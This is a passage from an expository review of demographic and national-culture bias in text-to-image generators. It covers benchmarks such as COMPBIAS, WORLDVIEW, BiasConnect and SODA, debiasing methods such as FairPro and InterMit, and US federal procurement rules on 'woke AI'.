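Park and colleagues posted their study in December 2025 and later revised it. Their benchmark, COMPBIAS, has 1,024 prompts, which describe 256 occupations at four levels of detail. The first level is a plain prompt such as "an accountant". The second adds one attribute ("male accountant"), and the third also adds an activity ("a male accountant is preparing financial reports"). For the fourth, the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct expanded the plain prompt into a long description. Adding one attribute at the second level tended to make the other attributes more skewed.

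The test used eight open models, with ten images per prompt from each. Two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 and two of FLUX.1 have older kinds of text encoder, while SANA1.5, Qwen-Image, FLUX.2 and OmniGen2 use a language model as the encoder.

The skew score is the scaled Fair Discrepancy, calculated for each prompt and averaged over prompts and attributes. Higher scores mean more skew, and the score leaves out any attribute that the prompt names. With only ten images per prompt, even a perfectly balanced generator would score about 0.25 to 0.3 by chance. Equal shares of each age group are also a strange target, because most people with jobs are adults.

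| Model | Plain occupation | Expanded prompt | Average of all four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | 0.773 | 0.861 | 0.823 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 0.756 | 0.841 | 0.806 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.805 | 0.851 | 0.825 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.837 | 0.859 | 0.842 |
| SANA1.5 | 0.845 | 0.878 | 0.862 |
| Qwen-Image | 0.848 | 0.881 | 0.867 |

(These scores use labels from InternVL3, one of three models that labelled the images.)

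The two models that use a language model have the highest averages. But they also differ from the others in their image networks and training data, so the table can't show that the language model is the cause. When GPT-4o labelled the images, the two FLUX.1 models scored 0.806 and 0.886, although they have the same kinds of text encoder. Kontext, the higher of the two, was more skewed than SANA1.5, which scored 0.859. When Park and colleagues switched to three bands of adult age, SANA1.5 scored 0.685, slightly below SD 3.5 Large at 0.699. Qwen-Image was the most skewed of the six models in all these checks, but SANA1.5's rank depends on who labels the images and which age bands are used.

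The comparison between plain and expanded prompts is stronger evidence, because the image model stays the same. Expansion raised the score on all six models, by 0.022 to 0.088. (With labels from Llama 3.2, SANA1.5 is an exception: its score fell from 0.857 to 0.848.)

One reason for the increase is that expanding a prompt can add gender and age. "A credit analyst" became "a young woman in her late twenties", and "an agricultural scientist" became a middle-aged man with a neatly trimmed beard. The description of a cab driver mentions "his weathered face". COMPBIAS has only one expansion per occupation, so all ten images of the credit analyst came from a prompt for a young woman. A product that wrote a new expansion for each image might produce less skew, provided the expansions didn't all describe a young woman.

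Adding detail to a prompt doesn't reduce the skew, even when the detail has nothing to do with the job. Kolli and colleagues tested 92 occupations in prompts with no setting, with a setting that suits the job, and with an unrelated setting, such as a doctor exercising in a park. The unrelated settings changed the scenery and framing more than the people. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image showed every dancer as a woman in all three kinds of prompt.

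### How much the system prompt matters

Park and colleagues call system prompts "a primary driver" of the skew, though the default ones look harmless. Qwen-Image's is a one-sentence instruction to give details such as the colour, shape, size and texture of the objects and background. SANA1.5's is an instruction to write an enhanced prompt with vivid details, and one of its two examples even turns a busy city street into a scene with "a diverse crowd of people in colorful clothing".

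Park and colleagues first tested the language models alone to see what these instructions do. They asked the models which of two sentences sounded more natural, such as "He is a plumber" or "She is a plumber", and recorded the probability of each answer. When they removed the system prompt, 27% of occupations that had leaned male became neutral, as did 36% of those that had leaned female.

They also had SANA1.5's language model write a text for each prompt. For "a farmer", all ten texts contained male words and all ten images showed men. Across the plain occupations, texts and images leaned toward the same gender 64% of the time. SANA1.5 doesn't use any such text when it generates an image, so the texts are only indirect evidence of what the embedding contains.

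The images are a more direct test, and their scores changed very little. Without a system prompt, the score for plain occupations fell from 0.859 to 0.845 on Qwen-Image and from 0.857 to 0.847 on SANA1.5. With InternVL3's labels, Qwen-Image's score fell from 0.848 to 0.844, which closed less than a twentieth of the gap to SD 3.5 Large. Its gender score rose slightly, from 0.904 to 0.910.

So the default system prompt can be at most a small part of the cause. The rest must come from other sources, such as the language model's training, the image network or the captioned images used to train it. However, removing the system prompt is an imperfect test, because a model trained with one may behave oddly without it.

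### How FairPro writes a system prompt

A better system prompt could reduce the skew even if a bad one explains little of it. FairPro, a method from Park and colleagues, writes a new system prompt for each request. It needs no extra training and uses the language model already inside the image generator.

Suppose a user enters "an accountant". The software first gives this prompt to the language model within a longer instruction to identify problems the original system prompt could cause, including stereotypes, a lack of diversity, and cultural or demographic assumptions. In Park and colleagues' example, the language model writes that people often picture accountants as male and middle-aged or older. In the same call, it writes a new system prompt requesting a person working in accounting and "various genders, ages, racial and ethnic backgrounds, body types, and abilities".

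The software keeps the new system prompt and discards the reasoning. It then puts the new system prompt in front of the user's unchanged words and encodes both together:

s_fair = LM(instruction, u) and e = f(u; s_fair)

Here LM is the language model, u the user's prompt, f the encoding step and e the embedding. The image network then works as usual. Writing the system prompt takes about 1.6 seconds, while generating an image takes about 35 seconds with Qwen-Image and 7 with SANA1.5.

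Because the user's words stay in the input, FairPro should keep any attribute the user states and vary the rest. In the published images for "a female data engineer", everyone is still a woman, but ethnicity and appearance vary. However, the instruction has no explicit rule about keeping stated attributes, and the skew score wouldn't show a failure to keep them because it ignores the attribute that the prompt names.

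The same feature limits what FairPro can do after prompt expansion. If an earlier step has rewritten "a credit analyst" as a description of a young woman, FairPro has no way to detect that the user never asked for one. On expanded prompts, FairPro lowered Qwen-Image's score only from 0.940 to 0.892.

FairPro also has no exception for history. Its diversity instruction applies to every subject, so a prompt for the Founding Fathers could produce the same mistake Gemini made. COMPBIAS contains only occupations, so it can't test this.

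### Fixed and request-specific instructions

Park and colleagues compared FairPro with simpler changes on the plain occupation prompts.

| Method | Skew, Qwen-Image | Skew, SANA1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Default system prompt | 0.859 | 0.857 |
| No system prompt | 0.845 | 0.847 |
| Fixed fairness instruction | 0.880 | 0.872 |
| Rewriting the user's prompt | 0.850 | 0.862 |
| FairPro without the user's prompt | 0.849 | 0.842 |
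| FairPro without step-by-step reasoning | 0.823 | 0.816 |
| FairPro in two calls | 0.801 | 0.791 |
| FairPro | 0.804 | 0.746 |

(Labels from Llama 3.2. Lower is more balanced.)

The fixed instruction was a general request for fairness that the language model wrote without seeing the user's prompt or considering possible biases. It scored worse than using no system prompt. FairPro scored much better, but it lost most of its benefit when the language model couldn't see the user's prompt. Each score comes from a single run, so differences of about 0.01 may be chance, but the fixed instruction and FairPro differ by 0.076 on Qwen-Image and 0.126 on SANA1.5.

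An instruction about fairness might make the images more skewed because it overcorrects. When Raza and colleagues added their fixed phrase to prompts for DALL-E 3, all ten CEOs and all ten software engineers were women, and ten women get the same skew score as ten men. The instruction may also be too general. If it doesn't mention accountants, it could change the embedding without moving it towards any other kind of accountant. We can't tell from Park and colleagues' scores which explanation is right.

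For gender alone, where there are two groups, FairPro's improvement can be expressed as a change in the larger group's average share of images, which is (1 + score)/2. On plain occupations, as labeled by InternVL3, FairPro lowered SANA1.5's gender score from 0.899 to 0.676, so the larger group's share fell from about 9.5 images in ten to 8.4. On Qwen-Image, it fell from 9.5 to 9.0. A perfectly balanced generator would average about 6.2.

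Much of the skew remains even with FairPro. It brought SANA1.5's average over all four attributes to 0.748 on the same labels, almost exactly where SD 3.5 Large started with no correction. FairPro only prompts for variety and doesn't set the odds of each group as a sampled modifier does.

On SANA1.5, FairPro reduced skew but also lowered the match between text and image, measured with CLIP, from 0.275 to 0.262. Versions of FairPro that reduced skew less also lowered this score less, with the two-call version scoring 0.267. Some of the drop could come from CLIP itself, which associates jobs with certain groups and may give a lower score to an image of an accountant from a group it doesn't associate with that job. On Qwen-Image, the score stayed at 0.277.

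FairPro depends on the language model working out which stereotype a prompt is likely to trigger. Dai and colleagues did not test FairPro, but their rewriting experiment on Qwen-Image shows how much this matters. They combined accuracy and stereotyping in one score:

S = 100 × average of Y(1 − b/5)

Y is 1 if the image matches the original prompt and 0 otherwise, and b is the image's stereotype rating from 0 to 5. Only images that match the prompt earn points, and less stereotyped ones earn more.

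| What the rewriting model knew about the stereotype | S |
|---|---|
| (No rewriting) | 27.4 |
| Nothing | 26.6 |
| The closest match from a database | 30.3 |
| A match from a different prompt | 26.2 |
| The right stereotype | 36.0 |

The database search found the right stereotype only 40% of the time. When Dai and colleagues removed the right entry for a prompt about an army commander, the search returned a contrast between smart and scruffy clothes instead of the relevant one between intimidating and kind. Similar prompts often have the same subject but involve different stereotypes.

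In the row marked "Nothing", the language model was given the prompt and told to reduce stereotyping, but the results did not improve. FairPro gives its language model a similar task, with more explicit guidance on what to look for. FairPro's better results suggest that the guidance helps, though the two studies used different prompts and scores.

Rewriting the user's prompt can work much better than it did for Park and colleagues. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) tested four language models on 14 job prompts for Stable Diffusion 3.5, with four images each. The original prompts produced 25.4% people of colour, while the rewritten ones produced about 55% with three of the models and 47.5% with Llama. Twelve of the original prompts produced only one gender. After rewriting, the usually missing gender was still absent for seven prompts with Llama,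 two with Mistral, one with ChatGPT and none with Claude.

ChatGPT and Claude often did better because they described specific, visible features. Llama often analysed the bias well but failed to turn its analysis into a good prompt. The samples are small, but this explanation fits the weak result Park and colleagues got from rewriting prompts with the smaller language models inside the image generators.

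### WORLDVIEW: rewriting and national culture

Park and colleagues could change the text stage of open models, but with commercial systems, outsiders can at most read the rewritten prompt, and only if the company returns it. Urman and colleagues used these rewritten prompts to audit DALL-E 3 in January 2025, Imagen 4 in March 2026 and GPT-Image-1.5 in April 2026.

The WORLDVIEW benchmark has 280 everyday subjects, such as "a living room", across 14 areas of life from housing to politics. Each subject appears once in English with no place named. It also appears in 31 combinations of language and place, such as "a living room in Italy", written in Italian. That makes 280 + 280 × 31 = 8,960 prompts.

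The first measure, "markedness", captures how much naming a place changes the rewritten prompt. A program turns the rewrites with and without the place into lists of numbers and calculates

markedness = 1 − cos(rewrite without a place, rewrite with a place)

A higher value means a bigger change. Some change is desirable because the user asked for Italy, so the useful comparison is between places. The United States had the lowest values (0.21 to 0.31, depending on the system), followed by the United Kingdom (0.24 to 0.35). Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47.

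Urman and colleagues conclude that the US is closest to the systems' unstated default. That is plausible, but the US and UK prompts were in English, like the baseline, while the Finnish ones were not, so the measure can't fully separate the effect of country from that of language.

The second measure, "flattening", is higher when the same few typical words turn up whatever the subject. It is the average of the share of added vocabulary that is distinctive to the place and the share of prompts that received at least one of the place's ten most distinctive words. If 18% of the added words for a country are distinctive and 90% of its prompts contain at least one of the top ten, flattening is (0.18 + 0.90)/2 = 0.54.

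Switzerland and the Nordic countries scored highest. The top ten words appeared in 77% to 96% of their prompts, although only 15% to 22% of the added vocabulary was distinctive. Urman and colleagues say that flattening requires both shares to be high, but a simple average can be high when only one of them is, so the share of prompts is the more informative figure here.

The rewrites added familiar national symbols. Those for Finland added snow, pine and birch, even to prompts about advertising, politics or family life. Those for Switzerland added chalets and fondue, those for Egypt pyramids and sphinxes, and those for Mexico sombreros and mariachi. When the prompt was "an opposition politician in Australia", DALL-E 3's rewrite put the politician in front of the Sydney Opera House with a koala in the foreground. The rewrite of a prompt about a person doing sports in Egypt described them running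 along the Nile with pyramids in the background.

### Do the added words change the pictures?

The images from the three commercial systems contained many of the same clichés as the rewritten prompts. That alone doesn't show the rewriting caused them, because an image model might draw a kangaroo for "Australia" even if the prompt hasn't been rewritten.

Urman and colleagues therefore gave GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites to two open models without a built-in rewriting step, FLUX.2-dev and a fast version of SDXL. They also gave these models the original prompts, with all other settings unchanged. A vision-language model then described every image so that the researchers could count how often each cliché appeared.

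| Word in the image description | Model and place | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "jack" (as in Union Jack) | FLUX.2, UK | 11.7% | 39.8% |
| "rain" | FLUX.2, UK | 0% | 8.8% |
| "desert" | FLUX.2, Australia | 0% | 14.3% |
| "kurta" | FLUX.2, India | 7.8% | 16.7% |
| "suburban" | FLUX.2, US | 1.8% | 12.9% |
| "jack" | SDXL, UK | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| "decker" (as in double-decker) | SDXL, UK | 1.1% | 12.8% |

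The same image model generated both sets, so its own biases can't explain the difference. Prompt length alone wouldn't add a Union Jack, though it might change a picture in many other ways. This is good evidence that the rewriting causes some of the stereotyping.

The rewriting does not cause all of the skew. For India, both image models drew markers such as bindis or dhotis when given the original prompts, and on SDXL the rewriting did not significantly increase the overall distance from the baseline images.

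The test covered only the US, the UK, Australia and India, because the language of a prompt can also affect the image. Urman and colleagues later added a case study of Switzerland, comparing prompts in German, French or Italian with English prompts, both original and rewritten. Rewriting added words such as "lederhosen" and "fondue" to the image descriptions, while changing only the language added unrelated words such as "billboard". The case study extends the result to one more country, but the other 24 of the 31 combinations have no such test. All of the rewrites also came from a single system, using a small language model that Urman and colleagues chose themselves.

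### From national culture to gender and race

WORLDVIEW shows that a rewriting step can add stereotyped details nobody requested, and that an image model will draw them. There is no obvious reason why this would happen with snow but not with a beard or a skin colour. Language models did insert such traits in Park and colleagues' expanded prompts.

But WORLDVIEW didn't measure how many men, women or members of each racial group the rewrites described, so a country's flattening score doesn't show the demographic mix of its images. A system could put every Finn in the snow and still show equal numbers of women and men, or it could describe Finland without clichés and still make every lawyer a man.

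Some of the published rewrites do mention people's attributes. For "a family", with no country named, DALL-E 3's rewrite described an East Asian mother, a white father and three children, one Black, one South Asian and one Middle Eastern. For "a couple", Imagen 4's rewrite specified a man and a woman on a beach at sunset. These are single examples, but the first adds racial variety in an unlikely combination, and the second rules out a same-sex couple.

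Six of the ten most distinctive words in DALL-E 3's rewrites for China were names of ethnic groups: Han, Uighur, Hui, Zhuang, Manchu and Tibetan. Its list for Morocco included "Berber", and its list for Cameroon included "Fulani" and "Bantu". The other two systems' lists for these countries contain no such names. DALL-E 3's rewriting apparently adapted its ethnic terms to the country, which would fit OpenAI's tuning. The lists don't give each name's frequency, so it is unclear whether the mix resembled China's population, which is overwhelmingly Han.

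Urman and colleagues suggest applying their method to gender by comparing the rewrites of prompts about women and men. That would show whether a system adds more clichés for one gender, but not how often a prompt for "a doctor" produces an image of a man. Measuring that requires counting people in images from plain prompts, as Balestri did with 3,200 images from two commercial systems. To isolate the effect of rewriting, researchers would also have to collect many rewrites of the same plain prompt and run them, along with the original, on a model that doesn't rewrite prompts.

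Such a test depends on companies still revealing the rewritten prompts. OpenAI and Google returned them through their APIs but not on their websites. Urman and colleagues had also planned to include xAI's system, but around March 2026 xAI began returning an empty string in place of the rewritten prompt.

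## BiasConnect and related tests: naming one attribute changes the others

A word such as "Asian" or "female" can change more than the trait it names. OpenAI tested DALL-E 3 with a prompt describing a woman playing the violin beside an Asian man strumming a guitar at a concert. The prompt didn't give the woman's ethnicity, but the word "Asian" made her look Asian too. When OpenAI replaced "Asian" with "African", the new word didn't affect the violinist. OpenAI published only a row of sample images for each word, so the example doesn't show how often either result occurs.

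The violinist example shows leakage between people, where a word meant for one person also affects another. A prompt for "a South Asian athlete" can change the athlete's gender as well as the ethnicity, because the model has learned to associate South Asian athletes with men. This second problem is a correlation between one person's attributes, so it occurs even when nobody else is in the picture.

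### Black doctors and white children

In 2023, Arsenii Alenichev and Patricia Kingori of Oxford and Koen Peeters Grietens of the Institute of Tropical Medicine in Antwerp tried to reverse the familiar global health image of a white doctor treating Black children. They prompted Midjourney 5.1 with phrases such as "Black African doctors providing care for white suffering children". Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that Midjourney could draw Black African doctors and white suffering children separately, but not together.

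In more than 350 images, the children were almost always Black, and Alenichev estimated that 22 showed white doctors. So the model apparently made everyone Black in most cases and less often swapped the races. Oxford's Ethox Centre describes a swapped image, in which a white doctor helps Black African children although the prompt asked for the reverse. Such an image still contains a Black person, a white person, a doctor and children, so a model that encodes which words are present better than how they fit together could easily produce it.

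Another 152 images came from prompts for traditional African healers helping white children. In 25 of them, white men wore beads and boldly printed clothes. Only one image showed a Black healer with a white child. The child was shirtless and wore several beaded necklaces, so the word "African" had probably also affected the child's clothes.

Alenichev didn't intend this as a rigorous study, and it covers one model from 2023. Some of the counts also reflect the model's defaults rather than failed modifiers. Of 150 images of HIV patients, 148 showed Black people, but the published example prompt, "HIV patient receiving care", names no race.

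Other generators have had the same difficulty. VentureBeat's *Meta's image generator has a problem with some mixed race couples* describes how a reporter for The Verge tried dozens of times to get Meta's generator to show an Asian man with a white wife. It kept returning two Asian people. The prompt "Asian woman with Caucasian husband" produced the one accurate mixed couple, but the man was noticeably older than the woman, even though the prompt didn't mention age. In 2026, *BiasIG* still found that eight open models had trouble with interracial couples.

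In *The elephant in the room*, Alenichev, Kingori and colleagues (2024) argue that correcting datasets and algorithms would be only a short-term fix, because the stereotypes come from decades of real photographs. They are probably right about the source, but Midjourney could already draw each half of the scene. Matching each word in the prompt to the right person more reliably might therefore have fixed much of this failure, even with the same photographs.

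When Nigerian filmmaker Malik Afegbua gave Midjourney prompts for a single person, such as "elegant African man on the runway", it produced "very tattered-looking, poverty-stricken people", according to Michigan Public. Afegbua got elegant older Africans only after adding about 40 reference pictures to the text prompts.

### How BiasConnect maps the links

*BiasConnect* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025) measured correlations between eight attributes: gender, age, ethnicity, body type, disability, emotion, clothing and setting. It tested 26 occupations on five open models, including Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 and FLUX.1-dev.

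To test whether specifying a musician's gender also changes their apparent age, BiasConnect generates 48 images each from "a photo of a musician" and from versions that specify a male or a female musician. MiniGPT-v2, a vision-language model, then answers a multiple-choice question about each attribute in every image. A statistical test checks whether the ages of the male and female musicians differ by more than chance. If they do, the program draws an arrow from gender to age. Repeating this for every pair of attributes gives a map of the links. The full test needs 33,696 images per model.

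An arrow shows that two attributes are linked, but not whether balancing one makes the other more or less even. To find out, the program pools equal numbers of male and female musicians, as a sampled modifier would, and calculates

sensitivity = d(age, plain prompt) − d(age, gender balanced)

Here d is the distance from equal shares. A positive sensitivity means that balancing gender made the age mix more even, and a negative one means that it made the mix less even. The same group's follow-up, *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues, 2025), rescaled d to run from 0 to 1. The scores in the two papers fit the formula

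d = Σ |p − 1/k| / (2 − 2/k)

where p is each group's share and k the number of groups.

In an invented example, the plain prompt gives 30% young, 40% middle-aged and 30% old musicians, nearly all of them men. The distance is 0.10. "Male musician" gives the same ages, but "female musician" gives only young women. Combining equal numbers of images from the two gendered prompts gives 65% young, 20% middle-aged and 15% old, a distance of 0.475. The sensitivity is 0.10 − 0.475 = −0.375. Balancing gender has made the age mix much less even, although no prompt mentioned age.

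Shukla and colleagues report a real case of this kind for musicians on Stable Diffusion 1.4, where increasing gender diversity skewed the ages. For athletes, balancing ethnicity made gender less balanced, and most of the South Asian athletes were men. The rescaled sensitivity was −0.40, equivalent to the larger gender's share rising by 20 percentage points, for example from 60% to 80%.

Some links between attributes help diversify images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, formally dressed librarians looked serious and informally dressed ones happy, so varying the clothes also varied the emotions. For salespeople, varying ethnicity diversified clothing more than naming the clothing did. Shukla and colleagues present this as a useful indirect strategy, but the effect could also reflect a stereotype. If the model gives each ethnic group its own typical outfit, clothing looks varied across the pooled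 images and the sensitivity is positive, even though everyone within a group dresses alike.

### How often does one fix harm another attribute?

Shukla and colleagues used the learned tokens of ITI-GEN, a debiasing method, to balance one attribute at a time on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 29.4% of cases, another attribute became more skewed.

The 29.4% rate includes every negative score, however small, and the measurements are noisy. If balancing one attribute had no effect on the others, many scores would still be slightly negative by chance, perhaps close to half. The rate therefore doesn't show that fixing one attribute usually harms the rest. The case for concern depends on the large negative scores, such as the one for athletes.

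The sensitivities calculated from ordinary words predicted the effects of the learned tokens fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.696 for the links that passed the statistical test. The correlation ranged from 0.399 for pharmacists to 0.997 for nurses, though nurses had only five links. Since learned tokens contain no words, this suggests that many of the links come from how the model represents an occupation rather than from a particular wording.

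Small scores are still unreliable. Shukla and colleagues found that changing 5% of MiniGPT-v2's answers shifted the sensitivities by 10%, and that removing 32 of the 48 images per prompt shifted them by 31.3%. The scores also depend on the reference distribution. Changing the target from equal shares to the distribution in 48 real photographs of programmers moved the score for varying clothes on the Kandinsky 2.2 model from +0.88 to −0.79, because most of the real programmers were informally dressed.

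Some evidence also suggests that the links differ between models. In *Evaluating diversity and stereotypes amongst AI generated representations of healthcare providers*, Agrawal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that DALL-E's male healthcare workers varied less in age than its female ones. The comparison used only five sets of four images for each sex. The paper names the model as DALL-E 3, but it dates the images no later than July 2023, before that model's release, so they probably came from DALL-E 2.

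### Balancing several attributes at once

The follow-up paper adds a method called InterMit. The user chooses which attributes to balance, a target mix for each and how much weight each should have. The software then works through four steps:

1. It multiplies each attribute's distance from its target by its weight and adds up the results.
2. It uses the sensitivities to find the attribute whose balancing should reduce this total most.
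3. It adds that attribute's terms to the prompts, in every combination with the terms already there.
4. It generates new images and repeats the process until the total falls below 0.35.

For a nurse, the first round might replace the plain prompt with two prompts, one set indoors and one outdoors. If the next round adds clothing, there are four prompts, because each setting appears with both formal and informal dress. Each prompt produces the same number of images.

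On Stable Diffusion 1.4, InterMit reduced the average total to 0.33, compared with 0.52 for ITI-GEN. For each occupation, Shukla and colleagues picked two to five attributes at random, 3.15 on average, and weighted them equally. InterMit needed to vary an average of only 2.38 of them. A person was visible in 99% of InterMit's images and 92.8% of ITI-GEN's. The comparison favours InterMit somewhat, because some tests required ITI-GEN to balance more attributes than its design allows.

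Stopping early can also leave an attribute skewed. For lawyers, gender and emotion were weighted equally, but InterMit varied only emotion before stopping at a total of 0.33. That total could mean that emotion was perfectly balanced while gender had a distance of 0.66, which is an 83/17 split. For chefs, InterMit varied both requested attributes, emotion and disability, and the total was still 0.69. Adding every combination of terms to the prompts helps only if the model's images reflect those terms.

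### "A female civil engineer"

Park and colleagues found a similar effect in newer models with COMPBIAS, the set of occupation prompts they used to test FairPro. Naming one attribute tended to increase the skew in the others. For example, the prompt "a female civil engineer" often produced images of white women with blonde hair. Measured with InternVL3's labels, the average skew rose in five of the six models and fell slightly in FLUX.1 Kontext.

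The attributes differ in a way the averages don't show. The table compares plain prompts with prompts that name one attribute, and each attribute's score excludes the prompts that name it.

| Unnamed attribute | SANA1.5, plain → one attribute named | Qwen-Image, plain → one attribute named |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.899 → 0.940 | 0.904 → 0.909 |
| Age | 0.793 → 0.756 | 0.823 → 0.786 |
| Ethnicity | 0.773 → 0.881 | 0.725 → 0.828 |
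| Appearance | 0.916 → 0.884 | 0.939 → 0.930 |

(Higher scores mean more skew.)

Most of the increase is in ethnicity. Age and appearance became slightly less skewed, so naming one attribute doesn't increase skew in every other attribute. Still, software that samples only "male" or "female" as a modifier could balance gender on these models while making the people shown more ethnically uniform.

FairPro offset much of this effect. For prompts that named one attribute, it reduced the ethnicity score from 0.881 to 0.751 on SANA1.5 and from 0.828 to 0.716 on Qwen-Image, both slightly below the plain prompts' scores.

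### SODA: cars for women and laptops for men

A demographic term can also change how objects look. Choi, Lee and colleagues tested this in *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, first posted in August 2025, using a method called SODA. They used prompts such as "car for women, one product only, no people", and a version that named only the object. The test covered eight everyday objects, nine demographic groups and five models. Each model made 20 images per prompt, for 8,000 in all. GPT-4o labelled eight visual features of each image, such as colour and shape.

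Cars for men were mostly sedans, while those for women were compact cars or hatchbacks. Flux 2 Pro made all 20 of its laptops for women rose gold. In 852 cases, or 26.6%, a feature was the same in all 20 images. Choi and colleagues describe the percentage as a share of the combinations of model, object and group, but there are only 360 of those. The percentage fits a total of 3,200 cases, which counts each of the eight features separately and includes the plain prompts. It therefore doesn't show that a quarter of the groups got 20 identical objects.

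The plain prompts also produced skewed results. The objects they generated most resembled those for middle-aged people and white people, and differed most from those for elderly people and women.

Some of the changes are reasonable responses to the prompt. A user who asks for a "car for women" is asking for the car to differ in some way, and when Imagen 4 and Flux 2 Pro drew menstrual cups for "cup for women", they followed a possible reading of the phrase. SODA shows that models associate groups with styles of object. Because it excluded people from the pictures, it doesn't show how often a prompt for "a female driver" would change the car.

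Choi and colleagues then tried to remove the stereotypes with a fixed phrase, "avoiding stereotypical styles", for cars and sofas on three models.

| Model | Difference between groups | Sameness within a group |
|---|---|---|
| Flux 2 Pro | −34.7% | −5.5% |
| GPT Image-1 | −32.8% | +9.9% |
| Qwen-Image | −24.6% | +19.3% |

On Flux 2 Pro, the phrase made the groups' objects more alike and each group's objects more varied. GPT Image-1 mostly replaced two defaults with one. Its cars for men and for women had been quite different and became nearly identical. The average change in sameness wasn't statistically significant, so the evidence for this replacement is weaker than for the groups becoming more alike. Even the phrase "with a wide range of styles" increased sameness by 6.8% on average.

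### Balanced totals with a missing combination

Suppose a generator shows a white man whenever the prompt is "a doctor". A developer adds one word to every prompt, "female" half of the time and "Black" the other half, and the model always follows it but changes nothing else. Out of 100 images, the result is:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| White | 50 | 0 | 50 |
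| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Gender and race are each evenly balanced, so each has a normalized entropy of 1. But the images include no Black women and no longer include any white men, so the normalized entropy over the four combinations of gender and race is only 0.5.

The solution is to sample the attributes jointly, by drawing a gender and a race for every image and adding both words to the prompt. With equal odds for each, "Black woman", "Black man", "white woman" and "white man" each go into a quarter of the prompts. If the reference distribution differs between groups, for example because a country's older nurses are more often women than its younger ones, the developer can set the odds of each combination directly. For a historical scene, some combinations should have odds of zero.

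Joint sampling controls how often each combination of attributes is prompted, but the images may not match the prompts. Suppose a developer samples from two genders and two ethnic groups, and prompts for South Asian women athletes produce South Asian men half of the time, while prompts for the other three combinations always work. If all four are prompted equally often, South Asian women make up 12.5% of the images instead of 25%. The developer could restore the balance by asking for South Asian women in half of the prompts, splitting the rest equally between the two combinations from the other ethnic group, and never asking for South Asian men, who would appear anyway. If fewer than half of the prompts for South Asian women worked, no set of odds would give equal shares.

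Joint sampling also leaves every unsampled attribute to the model. Sampling gender and race together would give the civil engineer a random ethnicity, but all the white women might still be blonde and all the engineers slim. Adding more attributes quickly becomes impractical, because the terms for BiasConnect's eight attributes make 6,912 combinations and a set of 48 images could include at most 0.7% of them.

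It also would not solve leakage between people. A prompt for a doctor and a child needs a separate draw for each, and the model has to apply each word to the right person. The prompts for Black doctors and white children named both groups, but Midjourney still got the combination wrong.

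## The US rule on "woke AI" and the dispute over which mix is right

Software that samples gender and race jointly still needs odds for each combination, and someone has to choose them. The US government joined the dispute over that choice on July 23, 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14319 on the AI that federal agencies buy. The order cites image generators to justify its rule, but the rule covers language models and doesn't specify what mix of people a prompt for "a doctor" should produce.

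### What the order covers

The first example in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the order published in the Federal Register, is a major AI model that "changed the race or sex of historical figures" in images, including the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The second is a model that refused to make images celebrating white people's achievements but made them for other races. The order names no company, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* links it to images that Google's Gemini and Meta's Imagine produced in 2024.

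The order binds the heads of federal agencies, who may buy only large language models (LLMs) that follow two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", requires truthful answers to prompts for factual information, with priority for historical accuracy. The second, "ideological neutrality", bars developers from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or they are "readily accessible to the end user". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as its example of an ideological dogma, and describes DEI as including "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs". The order places no duties on companies that sell nothing to the government.

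The order defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses". Stable Diffusion returns only pictures, so it falls outside the definition. ChatGPT is harder to classify because it generates both text and images. An agency that buys such a chatbot is buying an LLM, and the instructions that make it vary the people in its pictures could well come under the rule.

Because of the word "intentionally", the neutrality principle, on a plain reading, can apply to an attribute modifier but not to the skew the modifier was meant to counter. A developer who adds hidden words to prompts so that half of the doctors are women is making a deliberate choice. The default of mostly male doctors usually isn't deliberate, because it comes from the training images, their captions and the guidance setting.

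### From the order to contract terms

The White House Office of Management and Budget issued detailed guidance in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), dated December 11. Agencies must put compliance terms into every new solicitation or order for an LLM. They must also ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, user guides and a way to report outputs that break the principles. They may go further and request system prompts and bias test results. The guidance exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

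Under the last paragraph of the guidance, agencies that buy image or voice generators must use the guidance to decide which documents to request, but only "where practicable". Neither the order nor the guidance sets a target share for any group.

Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its own buyers in a May acquisition letter. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, was drafting a standard clause. Jenner & Block's *GSA issues a revised proposed clause governing AI data safeguarding requirements* compares two of the drafts. The March draft named DEI as a prohibited dogma. The June draft dropped that reference but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, where before they only had to make commercial efforts towards it.

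The final clause is much softer. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that it no longer bans embedding "partisan or ideological judgments". Contractors must make "reasonable efforts" to have the model prioritize accuracy ("historical accuracy" in the order), scientific inquiry and objectivity. But the government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers chatbots, agentic systems and other products in which a language model is a material feature, so a stand-alone image generator probably isn't covered.

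In a follow-up article, *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the changes as a sign of "how unworkable this requirement is both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, was less comfortable with them, because people disagree about what counts as ideological content.

GSA's clause took effect on October 19, 2026, though formal rulemaking is still to come. A day later, the Pentagon issued a memo calling compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplying contract templates (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). The order therefore still applies in late 2026. The budget office's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office extends it.

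### What should "a doctor" return?

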